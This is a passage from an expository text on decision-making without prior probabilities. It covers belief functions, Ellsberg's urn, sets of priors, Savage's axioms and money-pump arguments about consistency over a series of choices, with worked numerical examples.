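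This limit is tight in the medical case. A healthy patient has a 5% chance of testing positive, and the loss is then 1, although the score was 0.05. Grünwald's e-posterior limits the average ratio of loss to bound, whereas Martin's theorem limits only how often the ratio is large.

The rule performs well in the estimation problem where overestimating a mean is nine times as bad as underestimating it. Minimising the upper expected loss gives an estimate 1.32 standard errors below the average of the measurements, while the best fixed adjustment was 1.28. Both reduce the expected loss by the same factor to two decimal places, and by slightly more than Cattaneo's weighted-loss rule. Martin's score still overstates the expected loss, giving 2.45 when the true value is 1.76, in units of the loss from underestimating by one standard error.

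Martin, Shih-Ni Prim and Jonathan Williams extended the theory in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* (2026). They prove that each act's score approaches its actual loss as the sample grows, under smoothness conditions and for losses that vanish outside a bounded region. A Bayesian's expected loss does the same, so the two differ mainly when data are scarce. In models with enough symmetry, a simple transformation of a standard Bayesian posterior gives the possibilities. When they use data on mice exposed to chloroacetic acid to predict whether a mouse will die, the upper expected loss of either prediction is higher than its Bayesian expected loss.

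Someone who prefers ordinary expected losses can also turn the possibilities into a probability distribution. Martin (2025), in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, derives posterior distributions this way without a prior. To sample from such a distribution, one draws a level at random and then a point on the boundary of the confidence region for that level. The distribution gives each of those regions a probability equal to its stated confidence, but the false confidence theorem still applies to the distribution.

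None of this supplies the missing base rate. If a missed case does 10 units of harm, doctors who follow Martin's rule treat everyone who tests positive, as they would under the comparative rule. If it does 1,000 units, they treat everybody, because "sick" still has possibility 0.05 after a negative test, so not treating scores 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Treating everybody does about 18 times as much harm as treating only those who test positive. Martin assumes complete ignorance about the hypotheses, and acknowledges that this is arguably rare in practice. He has also worked on versions that use partial prior information.

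The possibilities give safe betting prices once the data are observed. Martin would pay at most N(A) for a ticket that returns $1 if A is true, and would sell one for no less than Π(A). Some probability distribution always lies between these limits, so no set of bets at these prices can produce a sure loss. If three hypotheses are equally supported, each has necessity 0, so he would pay nothing for a ticket on any of them, while a follower of Giang and Shenoy's theory might overspend on these tickets.

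But this protection for the prices does not extend to every choice that minimises upper expected loss. If the firm with two contracts considered them separately, it would still insure both and suffer the same sure loss as under Cattaneo's rule.

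## Belief functions and sets of probabilities

Martin's upper expected loss is a special case of a calculation from the theory of belief functions. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer built a general theory of evidence on it in a 1976 book. In this theory, evidence can support a set of hypotheses without favouring any of them over the others.

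### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m divides a total of 1 among sets of hypotheses. The mass on a set represents evidence that the truth is somewhere in that set, and nothing more specific. Two numbers then describe the support for a hypothesis A, whether simple or composite:

- the *belief* in A is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside A;
- the *plausibility* of A is the total mass on sets that share at least one member with A.

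The plausibility of A is therefore 1 minus the belief in "not A".

The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, put a mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the set "black or yellow", which gives:

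| | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A probability distribution puts all its mass on single hypotheses, so belief and plausibility are equal. If the sets that have mass are nested, the plausibilities form a possibility measure. The mechanic's possibilities of 1 for the battery, 0.6 for the fuse and 0.2 for the wiring come from masses of 0.4 on the battery, 0.4 on "battery or fuse" and 0.2 on all three. Someone who knows nothing puts all the mass on the full list of hypotheses.

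Shafer explains the masses by comparing evidence to a coded message. A sender picks a code at random, with known probabilities, and the message has a different meaning under each code. The mass on a set is the probability that the message means "the truth is in this set".

### Dempster's rule of combination

To combine two independent pieces of evidence, one

1. multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other;
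2. assigns the product to the members that the two sets have in common;
3. discards the products for sets with no common member, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose a witness says that the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn was black. With probability 0.6 the witness had a clear view and is right, and with probability 0.4 the statement is an uninformative guess. The evidence then has a mass of 0.6 on black and 0.4 on the set of all three colours.

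| | Witness: black (0.6) | Witness: any colour (0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urn: red (1/3) | Nothing in common, 0.200 | Red, 0.133 |
| Urn: black or yellow (2/3) | Black, 0.400 | Black or yellow, 0.267 |

Discarding the 0.2 and dividing the rest by 0.8 leaves 1/6 on red, 1/2 on black and 1/3 on "black or yellow". The belief in black rises from 0 to 1/2, and the plausibility of black rises from 2/3 to 5/6.

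Bayes' theorem is a special case of Dempster's rule. Shafer proposed representing data by a belief function whose plausibilities are the relative likelihoods. After a positive medical test with a likelihood ratio of 19, this function puts 18/19 of the mass on "sick" and 1/19 on "sick or healthy", so a doctor with no other information has a belief of 0.95 that the patient is sick. If the doctor adds the base rate of one in 10,000 as a second mass function, the rule gives a 0.2% probability of sickness, as Bayes' theorem did. The doctor can use a prior if there is one, but doesn't need one to get a result.

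The rule also distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, whereas a likelihood ratio can be 1 in both cases. If a patient tests positive once and negative once, combining the two results puts a mass of 0.486 on each of "sick" and "healthy" and 0.027 on the pair. But if the doctor multiplies the likelihoods first and then builds the belief function, both hypotheses have a relative likelihood of 1, and all the mass goes on the pair. The doctor is therefore nearly certain that the odds are even under the first order of calculation, and entirely ignorant under the second.

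### Four bets on Ellsberg's urn

The masses don't determine what to choose. Strat (2013), in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, argues that when information is too scarce, no theory can recommend an act without a further assumption. The main proposals differ in how they value a set of possible results:

- The *lower expectation* takes the worst result in each set and averages these over the masses. The *upper expectation* does the same with the best results.
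- A *weighted mix* gives some weight to the lower expectation and the rest to the upper, which extends Hurwicz's rule.
- Philippe Smets kept belief functions for reasoning but converted them to probabilities at the moment of choice, by dividing the mass on each set equally among its members. He called the results "pignistic" probabilities, from a Latin word for a bet.

For bets that pay $100 or nothing, with a weight of 0.6 on the lower expectation in the mix, the values in dollars are:

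| Bet wins on | Lower | Upper | Weighted mix | Smets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 66.7 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Red or yellow | 33.3 | 100 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Ellsberg reported that people often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single prior can produce both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Both choices follow from ranking bets by their lower expectation, or by any mix of lower and upper expectations that gives the lower more than half the weight.

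Smets's conversion gives every colour 1/3, so the chooser is indifferent in both cases. However one divides the colours, the conversion produces a single probability distribution, and none fits Ellsberg's pattern. For example, if one counts striped and plain yellow balls separately, black gets 2/9 and yellow 4/9, so the chooser prefers red to black but also "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Smets said that one should select a "betting frame" before converting, but Denœux points out that it isn't always clear how to select it.

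Smets defended the conversion as a protection against sure loss. According to Denœux, Snow disputed this, and Smets's rebuttal never appeared in print. Ellsberg's urn gives some reason to doubt Smets's claim. Before the draw, a ticket that pays $100 on red and refunds its price on yellow is worth $50, because the conversion makes red and black equally probable. If the chooser then learns that the ball isn't yellow, Dempster's rule moves the whole 2/3 from "black or yellow" to black, and the ticket's value falls to $33. A bookmaker who sells the ticket for $50 and buys it back for $33 gains $17 whenever the ball isn't yellow, and can make the profit certain with a small side bet on yellow.

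The lower expectation fits Ellsberg's choices but not those many people make in a related case. One urn holds 1,000 balls numbered from 1 to 1,000, and another holds 1,000 balls with an unknown mixture of those numbers. A bet on a particular number, such as 687, wins $100 if that number is drawn. Denœux and Shenoy report that many people would rather make this bet on the unknown urn. The lower expectation favors the known urn, where the bet is worth 10 cents, over the unknown urn, where it is worth 0. Under the weighted mix, the bet on the unknown urn is worth $40. But someone who would pay $40 for a ticket on any number in that urn could spend $40,000 on all 1,000 tickets to win $100, which is the fault already found in Giang and Shenoy's theory.

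According to Denœux, Strat interpreted the weight on the lower expectation as the chooser's probability that the ambiguity will turn out unfavourably. Like Giang and Shenoy's ρ, this probability isn't a prior for any hypothesis, because the chooser assigns it to an unfavourable result whichever colour they bet on.

### Jaffray's axioms

Jean-Yves Jaffray gave the weighted mix a foundation by extending von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms from lotteries with known probabilities to mass functions over results. Preferences are complete and transitive, vary continuously with the masses, and don't change when one mixes both options with the same third option. It follows that the value of an act is

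the sum over all sets B of m(B) × U(B),

where m(B) is the mass that the act puts on the set of results B, and U(B) is the value of getting some result in B with no further information. With ten possible results there are 1,023 such sets to value. Jaffray therefore added a dominance axiom: if B's worst result is at least as good as C's worst, and B's best is at least as good as C's best, then B is at least as good as C. U(B) then depends only on the best and worst results in B, and the chooser's degree of pessimism may vary with those two results.

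This seems wrong at first. A prize of $0, $1 or $1,000 becomes exactly as good as one of $0, $999 or $1,000. Denœux and Shenoy defend the conclusion with four acts whose results depend on states about which the chooser knows nothing:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act f | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Act g | 0 | 0 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Act f′ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
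| Act g′ | 0 | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Acts f and f′ can both lead to $0, $1 or $1,000, and acts g and g′ to $0, $999 or $1,000. By Jaffray's dominance axiom, the set with $1 is at least as good as the set with $999 because f dominates g, and the reverse also holds because g′ dominates f′, so the two sets are equally good. Under Smets's rule, they are worth about $334 and $666, so anyone who accepts the axiom has to reject that rule.

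The defence assumes that two acts are equally good if they put the same masses on the same results. f and f′ are then equally good, even though f dominates f′. Gustafsson found the same conflict in the axioms for complete ignorance. Someone who thinks a dominated act is always worse can keep Smets's rule by rejecting the assumption about masses.

In his review, Denœux treats Smets's rule and Jaffray's as the two main ways to rank every act, and notes that neither set of axioms uses Dempster's rule. Denœux and Shenoy include Dempster's rule in their axioms and drop the requirement that any two acts be comparable. For example, someone might prefer a $100 ticket whose odds they know nothing about to a 20% chance of $100, prefer a 30% chance to the ticket, and be unable to choose between the ticket and any chance in between. The bet on black is then worth between $13 and $20 and the bet on "red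 or yellow" between $47 and $53, so this person makes Ellsberg's choices. If one act's range lies strictly inside another's, the theory leaves them unranked.

Shafer wanted to replace utilities with goals. In a paper written in 1982 and published in 2016, he scores an act by taking each goal, adding the belief and the plausibility that the act achieves it, and multiplying that sum by the goal's weight. The act's score is the total over all goals. If the only goal is to win the $100, red scores 1/3 + 1/3 and black scores 0 + 2/3, so they tie. The other two bets also tie, so Shafer's rule doesn't yield Ellsberg's choices either.

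A little evidence can remove much of the disagreement. Denœux gives the investor who is choosing between four stocks a mass of 0.4 on scenario 1, 0.2 on "scenario 1 or 2", 0.1 on scenario 3 and 0.3 on all three scenarios:

| | Lower | Upper | Smets | Average of largest regrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock W | 29.0 | 35.6 | 31.8 | 40.5 |
| Stock X | 30.2 | 54.8 | 43.8 | 15.3 |
| Stock Y | 2.8 | 49.7 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
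| Stock Z | 22.3 | 49.3 | 33.4 | 24.3 |

When the investor knew nothing, each stock was the best choice under one of the rules. Now X is best on every measure.

### Sets of priors

A belief function also describes a set of probability distributions. For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black any probability from 0 to 2/3. The belief in a hypothesis is its lowest probability in the set, and the plausibility is its highest. The lower expectation of a bet is its lowest expected value over the set.

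The two interpretations give different answers when the chooser learns something. If she learns that the ball isn't yellow, Dempster's rule gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and black exactly 2/3. Updating each distribution by Bayes' theorem gives red anything from 1/3 to 1, because there may be no black balls. The second answer is clearly better here, because Dempster's rule suits evidence that resembles a coded message, whereas the 2/3 in this urn is the proportion of balls whose colours are unknown.

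People who accept a set of priors have three main rules for choosing:

- *Worst-case expected utility*: choose the act whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989.
- *Maximality*, from the statistician Peter Walley: an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected utility under every prior in the set.
- *E-admissibility*, from the philosopher Isaac Levi: an act is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set.

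The three acts from the discussion of minimax regret, which pay (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), show how these rules differ when the chooser allows every prior. A chooser who ranks acts by their worst case picks (4, 4). Maximality permits all three, because no single rival beats (4, 4) under every prior. E-admissibility excludes (4, 4), because no prior makes it the best of the three. Maximality also excludes it if the chooser can toss a coin between the other two.

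Maximality and E-admissibility both leave the investor with W and X. X has the higher expected payoff under most of the priors, but W has the higher one, 31.4 against 30.2, when scenario 1 has probability 0.6 and scenario 3 has probability 0.4.

### The thresholds that a set of priors yields

Take two simple hypotheses, A and B, and suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With a single prior, the threshold for acting on A is the prior odds against it. If the chooser accepts every prior probability for A from 0.1 to 0.5, those odds range from 9 to 1 down to even:

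| Likelihood ratio for A against B | Act with the lower expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Above 9 | A, under every prior |
| Between 1 and 9 | Depends on the prior |
| Below 1 | B, under every prior |

This rule has two thresholds, and evidence between them doesn't determine the choice. To justify the rule, the chooser needs only limits on the priors they take seriously, not a single prior. If a false alarm and a miss have unequal losses, the chooser multiplies both thresholds by the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

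In the medical example, suppose doctors know only that between one person in 10,000 and one in 1,000 has the disease. If a missed case does 10 units of harm and a needless treatment does 1, the likelihood ratio needed to justify treatment is about 1,000 at the lowest prior and 100 at the highest. A positive result with a ratio of 19 then doesn't justify treatment under any prior in the range. If a missed case does 1,000 units of harm, the thresholds are about 10 and 1, and doctors should treat. At 100 units, they are about 100 and 10, so the positive result justifies treatment under some of the priors but not others, and the range doesn't settle the choice.

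With only two acts, maximality and E-admissibility permit both in the gap. Someone who instead minimises the worst expected loss after seeing the data, without randomising, has a single threshold for switching between the acts. With equal losses and priors from 0.1 to 0.5, they act on A once the ratio reaches 3, as if A's prior probability were 25%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, they act on A once the ratio reaches about 0.11, as if the prior were 48%. The implied prior again changes with the losses, although the set of priors is the same.

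If the chooser allows every prior above 0 and below 1, no finite ratio is enough to settle the choice. Suppose the data favour A by a factor of a million. Someone whose prior for A was one in ten million still has posterior odds of about 10 to 1 against A. However high the ratio, some prior is low enough to outweigh it, so both acts remain permissible unless the data were impossible under one of the hypotheses. *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability* (Peden 2017) discusses this difficulty as the problem of inertia.

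A threshold therefore sets a minimum on the prior. With equal losses, someone who always acts on A at a likelihood ratio of 1,000 must rule out any prior that makes B more than 1,000 times as probable as A. This is why fixed thresholds fail in Gandenberger's urn example. With twenty tickets there are 1,048,576 possible fixed rules, and a threshold of 1,000 for each one requires its prior to be at least a thousandth of the prior for random selection. Together the fixed rules would then be at least about 1,049 times as probable as random selection, whose prior could be at most 0.1%. A likelihoodist who holds this threshold for every pair doesn't have to commit to one prior, but can't stay neutral about the priors.

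### What all Bayesians agree on

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, ask when all Bayesians would agree about the direction or strength of the evidence, whatever their priors. They split the law of likelihood into a weak law, under which data favour the hypothesis that makes them more probable, and a strong law, under which the likelihood ratio measures how much the data favour it.

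Say that data E support A over B at least as much as data F do if every Bayesian who knew that A or B was true would be at least as confident of A after E as after F. For simple hypotheses with nonzero likelihoods, Mayo-Wilson and Saraf prove that this holds exactly when

P(E|A)/P(E|B) ≥ P(F|A)/P(F|B).

A Bayesian comparing two pieces of evidence multiplies the same prior odds by one likelihood ratio or the other. For example, 5 heads in 10 tosses favour a fair coin over one with a 60% chance of heads by a factor of 1.2, and 50 heads in 100 tosses do so by a factor of 7.7. All Bayesians who give both hypotheses some probability will therefore find the longer series stronger evidence.

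The weak law follows if F was certain to be observed. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf also show that two sets of data lead every Bayesian to the same posterior exactly when their likelihoods are proportional, as the likelihood principle requires. They suggest the strong law may seem plausible only because it matches this kind of agreement.

A companion paper, *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism*, applies the standard to composite hypotheses. All Bayesians agree that data favour one composite hypothesis over another exactly when the lowest likelihood in the first is above the highest in the second. After the five tosses without heads, for example, they all agree that the data favour a chance of heads of 1/4 over "1/2 or 3/4". They disagree on whether the data favour "1/4 or 3/4" over 1/2, because someone who had thought 3/4 much more probable than 1/4 would lose confidence in the pair. The maximum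 rule favours the pair whatever the prior probabilities.

The weak law holds under assumptions much weaker than the laws of probability. Lavoisier, for example, used no statistics when he judged that his experiments counted against the phlogiston theory of combustion. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf consider people who can judge only that one thing is more likely under one supposition than another thing is under a second, and whose judgements meet conditions too weak to imply the laws of probability. These people still agree that data favour A over B exactly when the data are more likely given A than given B. But the strong law has no counterpart because there is no ratio to calculate, so nobody could state a threshold of 8. As with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rankings, the result supports ordering hypotheses but not assigning them numbers.

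But the agreement is about how the evidence changes people's opinions, and they may still choose different acts because they started from different odds.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person can't have a set of priors. He starts with a case that seems to call for one. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence doesn't seem to justify a probability of exactly 54% that the next object is toothpaste, and a range such as "somewhere between 10% and 80%" seems more natural.

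Now suppose someone has that range for rain tomorrow, cares only about money, and knows in advance that they will be offered two bets, one right after the other:

| | Rain | No rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets gains $5 whatever the weather, so refusing both is a mistake. Someone with a single probability never makes this mistake, because Bet A is worth taking below 60% and Bet B above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. But with a range from 10% to 80%, maximality and E-admissibility permit refusing each bet when it is offered. Someone who judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value has to refuse both, since that value is −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B.

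The person could evaluate every bet at the midpoint of the range, 45%, and would then take both bets. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to them, and Elga sees no point in rejecting precise probabilities while accepting precise prices. They could instead narrow the range to between 60% and 80% after refusing Bet A, which would lead them to take Bet B, but refusing a bet is no evidence about the weather.

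They could also require their choices to fit together, so that if they refuse Bet A, they must take Bet B. Elga replies that someone who refused Bet A and someone who was never offered it face the same possible gains and losses from Bet B. If both care only about money and have the same beliefs about rain, refusing Bet B can't be irrational for only one of them.

Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. He thought that people need not base two different decisions on the same probability, and that requiring this would make their judgements too rigid over time. His position is consistent, but a person who refuses both bets gives up the $5.

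More recent defenders of imprecise probabilities prefer to evaluate whole plans. At each step, the agent excludes any act that would complete a plan that is worse, under every prior, than another plan available at the start. This rules out refusing Bet B after refusing Bet A and so prevents the loss, but the defenders have to deny Elga's claim that past offers are irrelevant. They can say that rationality applies to a course of action as well as to each act in it.

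A critic may object that someone who avoids every such loss will act as if they had a single prior, and might as well adopt it. The defenders answer that a distribution which fits a person's choices need not be what the person believes, and one could give much the same answer about Wald's theorem. They also don't think one can recover a single prior by weighting the members of the set, since the evidence rarely settles those weights either. They concede that the ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary, and this affects the thresholds. For example, lowering the smallest acceptable prior from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the upper threshold from 9 to 19.

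A set of priors also affects choices differently from a single prior. Someone with a single prior who is exactly indifferent between two acts should switch to whichever gains the slightest advantage. But someone whose priors range from 0.1 to 0.5 remains just as undecided when the likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 3.5. Defenders of imprecise probabilities say this person can choose on other grounds, such as a moral duty that doesn't depend on the disputed probabilities, instead of inventing a best guess.

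But evaluating plans limits that freedom. Suppose the priors for A run from 0.1 to 0.9, both mistakes are equally bad, and a free observation points to the true hypothesis two times out of three. The likelihood ratio will be 2 or 1/2. Both values lie between 1/9 and 9, so the chooser may still act on either hypothesis after the observation. Always tossing a coin makes them wrong half the time, while always acting on the better supported hypothesis makes them wrong a third of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. The comparative rule therefore beats the coin under every prior, even though no single observation is strong enough to decide between the acts. Always acting on A and always acting on B also remain permissible, because each is best under some of the priors.

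## Savage's axioms and consistency over a series of choices

Someone with a set of priors had to evaluate whole plans instead of single bets to avoid Elga's loss. Other rules also led to faults over several decisions. Someone following them could, for example, pay more for a set of tickets than the tickets could return, or adopt a plan before a test and prefer a different one afterwards. The most general argument against deciding without probabilities is that some fault of this kind is unavoidable. It starts from a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954.

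### Savage's theorem

In Savage's theory, an act gives a result in every state of the world, and a person has preferences among acts. There are no probabilities at the start. Four of his axioms do most of the work:

1. *Ordering.* The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. *The sure-thing principle.* If two acts have the same results whenever some event fails to happen, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared results are.
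3. *State-independence.* Replacing a result with a better one in some event improves an act, unless the person treats the event as impossible.
4. *Comparative probability.* Which of two events the person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.

The other two axioms are technical. The person must not be indifferent among all acts, and for any strict preference, it must be possible to divide the states into events so small that changing a result in any one of them doesn't reverse the preference. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all six axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution.

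Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and would also buy if he knew the Republican was, so he should buy without knowing who will win. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) shows that Savage's second axiom is equivalent to a general form of this reasoning if the person satisfies his first axiom.

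The theorem doesn't determine which probability to use, and someone who is nearly certain that every deck is a trick deck can satisfy all the axioms. It also doesn't show that the person believes the probability derived from their preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers stress that these probabilities may have little to do with the person's actual beliefs, although beliefs of that kind seem the best explanation of such orderly preferences.

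### The axioms that each rule gives up

| Rule | Axiom given up | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote among states, with additive weights | Ordering | Strict preferences can form a circle |
| Vote among states, with possibilities | Ordering | Indifference isn't transitive |
| Minimax regret, comparing acts in pairs | Ordering | Strict preferences can form a circle |
| Weighted-loss rule | Sure-thing principle | A large shared loss makes unequal acts tie |
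| Belief functions, using the lower expectation | Sure-thing principle | Permits Ellsberg's choices |
| Sets of priors, using the worst case | Sure-thing principle | Permits Ellsberg's choices |
| Sets of priors, using maximality or E-admissibility | Ordering | Leaves some acts incomparable |

The comparative rule is missing from the table because it satisfies both axioms whenever a single hypothesis has the highest likelihood. Someone who follows the rule then chooses like a Bayesian who is certain of that hypothesis. The rule fails the continuity axiom when the list of hypotheses is finite, but so does every Bayesian with the same list. Savage's axioms therefore don't exclude the comparative rule for choices made at one time.

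The fault appears when more data come in. Suppose a coin is either fair, or lands heads 90% of the time, or lands heads 10% of the time. An expert who is right 60% of the time, whether a coin is fair or biased, says it is fair. The next toss changes the likelihoods as follows:

| | After the expert's opinion | If the toss lands heads | If the toss lands tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
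| 90% heads | 0.40 | **0.36** | 0.04 |
| 10% heads | 0.40 | 0.04 | **0.36** |

Before the toss, a follower of the comparative rule bets at even stakes that the coin is fair. After the toss, whichever way the coin lands, she bets that it is biased. If she starts with a bet on "biased", she will pay a cent to swap it for a bet on "fair", and another cent after the toss to swap back. She ends up with her original bet and two cents less. No Bayesian would make both swaps, because the expected value of a bet before the toss is an average of its expected values after heads and after tails.

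A threshold doesn't prevent this. Suppose Gandenberger's machine has ten tickets, and earlier evidence favours random selection over each fixed rule by a factor of 10. Someone with a threshold of 10 acts on the hypothesis of random selection. Whatever the machine selects in one run, the data then favour some fixed rule over random selection by a factor of 1,024/10, or about 102, so this person switches to that rule.

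### The Burks–Hammond argument

The philosopher Arthur Burks in 1977, and the economist Peter Hammond independently in 1988, argued that consistency over time requires the sure-thing principle. Wakker (1999), in *Justifying Bayesianism by Dynamic Decision Principles*, divides their reasoning into four steps, which he illustrates with a choice between two prizes. One prize is a certain $10 million. The other is $50 million unless a card drawn from eleven blue cards is number 11, in which case it is nothing. Wakker then changes the situation a little at a time:

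1. The card comes from a pack of 100, of which 89 are red. A red card wins nothing. The chooser sees that the card is blue and then picks a prize.
2. The chooser has to announce the choice just before the draw.
3. The situation is the same, but the description presents it as a choice between two lotteries.
4. The chooser learns the colour and the number at the same moment, so the choice is between an 11% chance of $10 million and a 10% chance of $50 million.

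Each step relies on a principle. The first is *forgone-event independence*, which means the chooser should ignore the red cards once the card turns out to be blue. The second is *dynamic consistency*, which means the best choice if the card is blue doesn't depend on when the chooser makes it. The third is that the way the choice is described makes no difference, and the fourth is that only the final chances of each prize matter. Anyone who accepts all four must choose the same prize at the beginning and at the end.

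Of 26 people Wakker asked, mostly econometricians, 18 took the certain $10 million in the original choice but the chance of $50 million in the last version, so they have to reject at least one of the principles. The probabilities in this example are known, but Wakker says the argument also covers choices without known probabilities, where it leads to the sure-thing principle. The argument assumes ordering throughout, so it isn't an objection to someone who uses maximality and finds some acts incomparable.

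Wakker applies the same principles to significance tests. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher wants to test at the 5% level whether the true value is 0. With a working instrument, the researcher should reject 0 when the reading is above 1.65. Now suppose the instrument had a 50% chance of failing, in which case it would have shown 0. Rejecting above 1.28 has a 10% error rate when the instrument works, and so a 5% error rate overall. In the theory of Neyman and Pearson, the researcher should use 1.28 even after seeing that the instrument worked. This violates forgone-event independence. In practice, researchers tend to check first whether the instrument worked and then use 1.65, which violates dynamic consistency. A fixed threshold on the likelihood ratio violates neither principle in this case, because a given reading from a working instrument has the same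 ratio whether or not the instrument might have failed.

### Ellsberg's choices in two stages

In Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, many people would rather bet on red than black if yellow pays nothing, but on black than red if yellow also wins. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, examine what happens when such people learn something between two choices.

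Suppose a woman will receive $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she will hear this and can then bet on red or black to win $100. She accepts every possible mixture of black and yellow, ranks acts by their lowest expected value, and updates each prior by Bayes' theorem. The lowest expected values in dollars are:

| | Before the draw | After hearing that the ball isn't yellow |
| --- | --- | --- |
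| Bet on red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Bet on black | 66.7 | 0 |

Before the draw, she plans to bet on black, because black and yellow together make up exactly 60 balls. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she switches to red, because there might be no black balls. This switch can cost her money whichever ball is drawn. If she doesn't foresee it, she will pay $1 to enter this arrangement instead of accepting a free ticket on "red or yellow". She then bets on red, so she has paid $1 for the ticket she could have had for free.

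If she foresees the change, she will pay up to $33 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow, so that she has to choose before the draw. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange because a lack of information is the usual reason for not having a single probability.

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) shows that the problem doesn't depend on how one represents uncertainty. Suppose someone would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on drawing a red ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls, and would rather bet on tails than on black. They will learn only whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches red and tails matches black.

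If the results match, bets on heads and red win together, as do bets on tails and black, so the bets in each pair are equally good. If the results don't match, heads wins exactly when black does, and tails wins exactly when red does. If the person finds red at least as good as heads given a mismatch, then red is at least as good as heads whatever they learn, although they originally preferred heads. If they instead find heads better than red given a mismatch, they must also find black better than tails. Black is then at least as good as tails whatever they learn, although they originally preferred tails. In both cases, they lose one of their original preferences whether or not the results match.

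A dealer can exploit this in the case of heads and red. The dealer gives the person a ticket on heads with a tiny deduction from its value, then offers to keep quiet about whether the results match in return for a small fee. If the person refuses, the dealer will reveal whether the results match and offer to exchange the ticket for one on red without the deduction. The person knows they would accept the exchange, and would rather have the heads ticket even after paying the fee, so they pay. They could have kept the heads ticket for free by refusing both offers.

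Elga and Gustafsson assume that the person's preferences are complete and transitive before and after the news, and that the person ignores what tickets would have paid in states the news has ruled out. Their argument doesn't cover incomplete preferences, although Gustafsson has argued separately that these also expose people to such losses. They acknowledge many objections to treating exploitability as proof of irrationality.

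### Ties and reversals under the weighted-loss rule

Under Cattaneo's weighted-loss rule, a large shared loss can make unequal acts tie, but it can't make the worse act rank higher. Suppose two acts have weighted losses of 1 and 2 under one hypothesis and both have c under another. The first act's maximum loss, the larger of 1 and c, is never more than the second's, the larger of 2 and c. So if the event in the sure-thing principle is a set of hypotheses, changing the shared results can create or break a tie but can't reverse a strict preference.

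The event "yellow" in Ellsberg's urn is different. The hypotheses are the possible numbers of black balls, from 0 to 60, and each gives yellow some probability. The chooser therefore calculates an expected loss under each hypothesis before applying the weights. Suppose yellow pays nothing, and missing the $100 prize counts as a loss of 100:

| | Score before the draw | Score after hearing that the ball isn't yellow |
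| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on red | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Bet on black | 100 | 33.3 |

If there are k black balls, the probability that the ball isn't yellow is (30 + k)/90, and this is also the relative likelihood of k after the news. A bet on black then loses with probability 30/(30 + k). Multiplying this probability by the relative likelihood gives 1/3 for every k, so the score is 33.3. For a bet on red, the product is k/90, which is highest when k is 60.

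The chooser plans to bet on red but then bets on black, so the rule reverses a strict preference. She would pay up to $33 to avoid hearing about yellow. With bets at even stakes, the weighted-loss rule leads to the same two exchanges as the comparative rule in the example of the coin and the expert.

### Resolute and sophisticated choosers

One reply is that a rational person makes a plan and keeps to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser in Ellsberg's urn bets on black as planned, so nobody can exploit her by telling her whether the ball is yellow. But she has to reject forgone-event independence, since her choice between red and black depends on what yellow would have paid.

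Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that she then takes past costs into account. Suppose she could pay $30 before the draw to add a $100 prize for yellow. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on black, with a lowest expected value of $36.7. Otherwise, it is to bet on red, with a lowest expected value of $33.3. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, she therefore bets on black if she paid and on red if she didn't, even though the $30 is already spent and the bets offer the same prizes whether or not she paid.

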